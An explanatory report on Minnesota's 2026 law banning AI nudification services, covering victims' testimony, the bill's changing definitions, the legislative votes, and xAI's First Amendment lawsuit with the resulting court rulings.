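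Guistolise testified that the man had made multiple pornographic videos and images of her from a family photo. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks. When she goes out to dinner with her husband, she still looks around and wonders "who knows that I am one of them?" She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives, and expects to have to tell future employers too.

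Hurley told the committee that, besides missing two months of work, she had used up her savings and gone into debt while she tried to recover and helped to identify and notify the other women. She also feared that a stranger could run a reverse image search on the pictures, find her workplace and turn up there.

No legislator questioned the women's accounts or the bill that day, because the committee ran out of time for discussion. It laid the bill over, as the Senate committees had done in 2025, but for a much shorter time. The House's civil law committee held a hearing on March 26.

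### The other evidence before legislators

The handouts for the February hearing ran to about a hundred pages. RAINN reported that 16 nudify websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. It also passed on an account from another woman, whose Instagram photos a man had turned into deepfakes and posted on several porn sites under her name. She didn't find out for more than seven months. Her case shows the harm caused by sharing deepfakes, which Minnesota's 2023 law already covered.

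Much of the rest was about children. Federal prosecutors had charged a Minnesota school district employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to make sexual abuse images of them. At one school, tenth-grade girls told administrators that boys in their class were passing around fake explicit pictures of them. Boys in several other states had done the same, sometimes in the lunchroom or on the school bus. The handouts also described a guide for pedophiles, identified by the Internet Watch Foundation, that recommended using nudify tools to blackmail children.

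These cases probably did more than the women's cases to make a vote against the bill unthinkable. But they are weaker evidence of a gap in the law, because the boys shared the pictures and sexual images of real children were already illegal. The three women were adults, and as far as anyone knew, nobody had shared the pictures that harmed them.

RAINN's submission for the March hearing described "a prominent social media site" that had launched a one-click tool for editing images and posting the results. A study of the first 11 days estimated that about 65% of the images were photorealistic and sexualized, a total of 3 million, or 190 a minute. Of these, 23,000 were of children. RAINN did not name the site, but *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, attributes the same numbers to Grok on X.

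The average of 190 images a minute, or more than 11,000 an hour, exceeds the peak of 6,700 an hour in the other published estimate, so the researchers presumably counted different things. "Sexualized" is also a wider category than "nude", so the 3 million figure is not a count of the images the bill would have banned.

The bill began with a face-swap site and a group of adult women, and the Senate committee wrote its central definition in March 2025, about nine months before the Grok scandal. Minnesota has since told the courts that it adopted the ban to combat the child sexual abuse material that products like Grok generate, but that explanation is at best incomplete.

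### What changed between the two bills

The Minnesota Legislature's final text, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, keeps the two-part definition from March 2025. A picture must show an intimate part not shown in an original picture of an identifiable individual, and it must be realistic enough to pass for that person's body. The first version of SF 1119 left realism optional. Because the final text always requires it, a girl whose classmates pass around a crude fake has no claim under the law.

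Legislators also defined "identifiable individual", which the 2025 texts had not done. A person is identifiable if she can recognize herself in the picture, if somebody else can recognize her, or if personal information appears with it. This definition fits the Minneapolis case, where Kelley recognized some of the women by sight and needed facial-recognition software to identify others.

The biggest addition is an exemption for services that require a user's "technical skill". The law defines this as substantial use of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the result. Hanson said the change was meant to respect art and the First Amendment, and FOX 9 reported that it would protect legitimate uses of apps like Photoshop. Hoggard's *Nudificaton ban* quotes Kelley making the same distinction: "It's the instantaneous, without human involvement, that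 should be banned."

The line is sensible, but it doesn't follow from her argument that the harm lies in creation, since a woman is no better off if a man makes the picture by hand. The exemption makes more sense as a response to scale, because few people have the skill or patience to do this to 80 women. It may also protect less than it seems to, because if a professional editing program adds a button that undresses people, using it requires no skill and the company would need to disable it in Minnesota.

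The law still does not make users liable. According to the House's report on the February hearing, victims could sue the person who created the image, but the law allows suits only against those who violate its ban on running or advertising a nudify service. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the House's research staff, also describes liability for companies but not for users.

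### A face swap under both definitions

No court has applied either definition to a face swap, so this is only a reading of the text. Suppose a user uploads a Facebook photo of a clothed Anna and a pornographic video of Beth. The site returns the video with Anna's face on Beth's body.

As first printed, SF 1119 covered an alteration that met either of two tests. The first was whether it revealed an intimate part that "the original" did not show. The swap probably fails that test, because the site altered Beth's video, which already showed the intimate parts. The second was whether a reasonable person would take the body for Anna's, so the bill covered a convincing swap.

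HF 1606 requires both conditions, but the first is now easier to meet because the comparison is with "an original" picture of an identifiable individual. Anna's Facebook photo is such a picture, and it shows her clothed. That photo should be enough, because legislators wrote "an original" and not "every original", though the site's lawyers could argue that Beth is identifiable too and that her video did show the body. The outcome then depends on the realism condition. The skill exemption would not help the site, since its user only uploaded two files and clicked.

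So both definitions cover a face swap only if it is convincing. Judging by Kelley's description of her face "very realistically" on another body, the man's images would have qualified.

Beth may also have a claim. The law lets "an individual depicted" in a nudified picture sue, and the video mostly depicts her. Legislators probably didn't have her in mind, but the site also used her body without her permission.

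### The votes

The House passed the bill 132–1 on April 23. Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, spoke against it and presumably cast the one opposing vote. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*, Roach called the material "vile" but objected that the bill targeted software makers instead of perpetrators. He added that it would not stop anyone who knew how to nudify a picture without such a service.

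Roach had a point, because the man in this case could do the same thing again through a foreign website without committing a crime under the new law, as long as he kept the pictures to himself. Hanson answered that creating the content was the root cause and that existing law was too weak to catch many of the perpetrators. She thanked the women for telling their stories. Her colleagues also rejected, along party lines, an amendment to require pornography sites to verify users' ages.

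The Senate set SF 1119 aside in favor of the House bill on April 28 and passed HF 1606 the next day, 65–0. Governor Walz signed it on May 7. The law took effect on August 1 and applies only to claims that arise on or after that date, so the three women cannot bring claims under it over the images they found in 2024.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Its main argument is overbreadth, a First Amendment doctrine that lets a court strike down a whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. xAI objected to what the law's wording covers beyond nonconsensual nude images. It accepted that Minnesota may want to stop people from spreading those images, and said it bans users who make them.

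The law's wording is broad, mainly because of how it defines an intimate part. The 2025 rewrite had replaced the first bill's definition with a wider one from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh and does not limit "breast" to women. xAI's examples therefore include shirtless men and people in swimwear. One is an AI picture of politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. Another shows a male politician as a bare-chested strongman. FOX 9 had unintentionally produced a similar example for its report on the bill by using free AI apps to turn an innocent photo of a reporter into a convincing shirtless one.

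xAI also complained that the law has no exception for art, journalism, medicine or consent, and that a company is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the rule. Existing laws against sharing such images, it argued, would restrict less speech.

The day after the August hearing, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI. A year earlier, Kelley had told CNBC she worried that the administration would sacrifice women like her to the AI race. The filing put the federal government against the ban, but it doesn't prove she was right about the motive.

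### The state's reply

Ellison's lawyers first argued that Grok's image tool is a product, not speech, and that xAI could not sue on behalf of users who want to make nudified images, because it bans those users and has sued some of them. They wrote that the law regulates what a tool can do, which is the argument about conduct that Maye Quade made in 2025. That argument still has the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether the tool broke the law without looking at the picture.

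Their answers to xAI's examples are less convincing. On swimwear, they said the ban covers "only" a fully clothed person whom an AI tool puts into a speedo, not a swimmer who chooses to appear in one. That concedes xAI's point that the law covers images many people would not call nude. On satire, they argued that the realism condition exempts parody because nobody takes parody for fact. But the condition is about whose body the image seems to show, and a viewer can know that a governor never wrestled and still think the chest in the picture is his. In the same brief, they said the strongman picture is acceptable if somebody makes it without an automatic tool, for instance in Photoshop, which suggests that making it with Grok is not.

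The state has a stronger argument about proportion. Even if a few joke pictures fall under the ban, xAI has to show that such cases are substantial compared with the ban's legitimate applications. It gave no figures for those cases, but on abuse it reported that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

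Much of the brief's opening pages describes the women's testimony as evidence of why legislators acted. The testimony bears most directly on xAI's argument that the state's interest differs when someone only creates an image and when someone also spreads it, which the lawyers answered mainly in a footnote. They replied that Grok disseminates an image by delivering it to the user, which was Maye Quade's reading of the 2023 law, and that the injury happens "at the moment of nudification". Hurley's debts and Kelley's absence from work are good evidence for the second reply, because both women suffered these losses even though no images are known to have been shared.

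*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes testimony from Minnesotans whose nudified images were "hosted on social-media platforms". That description doesn't match what is known about the three women's images, and it makes their case look like the kind that earlier laws already dealt with.

### The rulings

Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota denied xAI's request for an emergency order on July 31. xAI had filed the request three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after Walz signed it. Frank wrote in *Order* (2026) that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate."

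On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, largely for the same reason. He found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state and called the harm from nudification technology "undisputed". But he didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), from the legal news service MLex. xAI appealed the same day. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reported that Frank declined a few days later to block the law during the appeal.

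The law had some effect even before the September ruling. MPR News (2026) reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* that xAI had said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in the state. Maye Quade had said in 2025 that companies would only need to switch off one function, and she seems to have been right, at least for a large American company.

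On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, gave xAI the injunction Frank had refused. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges evidently didn't think xAI's delay was enough reason to deny the injunction. They may also think xAI is likely to win on free speech, but that is a guess.

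### What the October order covers

The appeals court probably blocked enforcement only against xAI, although headlines said it had blocked or paused the law. xAI's original motion asked Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI", and the appeals court granted xAI's request. Federal courts have also had little room to protect companies outside a lawsuit since the Supreme Court limited such injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). If the order follows the motion, Ellison can still seek penalties from DeepSwap or any other nudify service. Only the order's exact wording could settle this, and news reports paraphrase it. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the law as "on hold" without saying for whom.

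A Minnesotan whom someone nudified with Grok after August 1 could probably still sue xAI under the law's private right of action. xAI sued only Ellison, in his official capacity, and an order against him does not ordinarily bind private plaintiffs. xAI would raise the same First Amendment defense in the victim's case, and a judge might well wait for the Eighth Circuit before ruling on it. The victim would also need a lawyer willing to bring a case under a law that most news reports describe as suspended.

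The state said in October that it would keep defending the law. By early December the Eighth Circuit did not appear to have decided the appeal, and no court had explained whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Ellison has asked Frank to dismiss xAI's lawsuit, but Frank put that request on hold on September 1, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.
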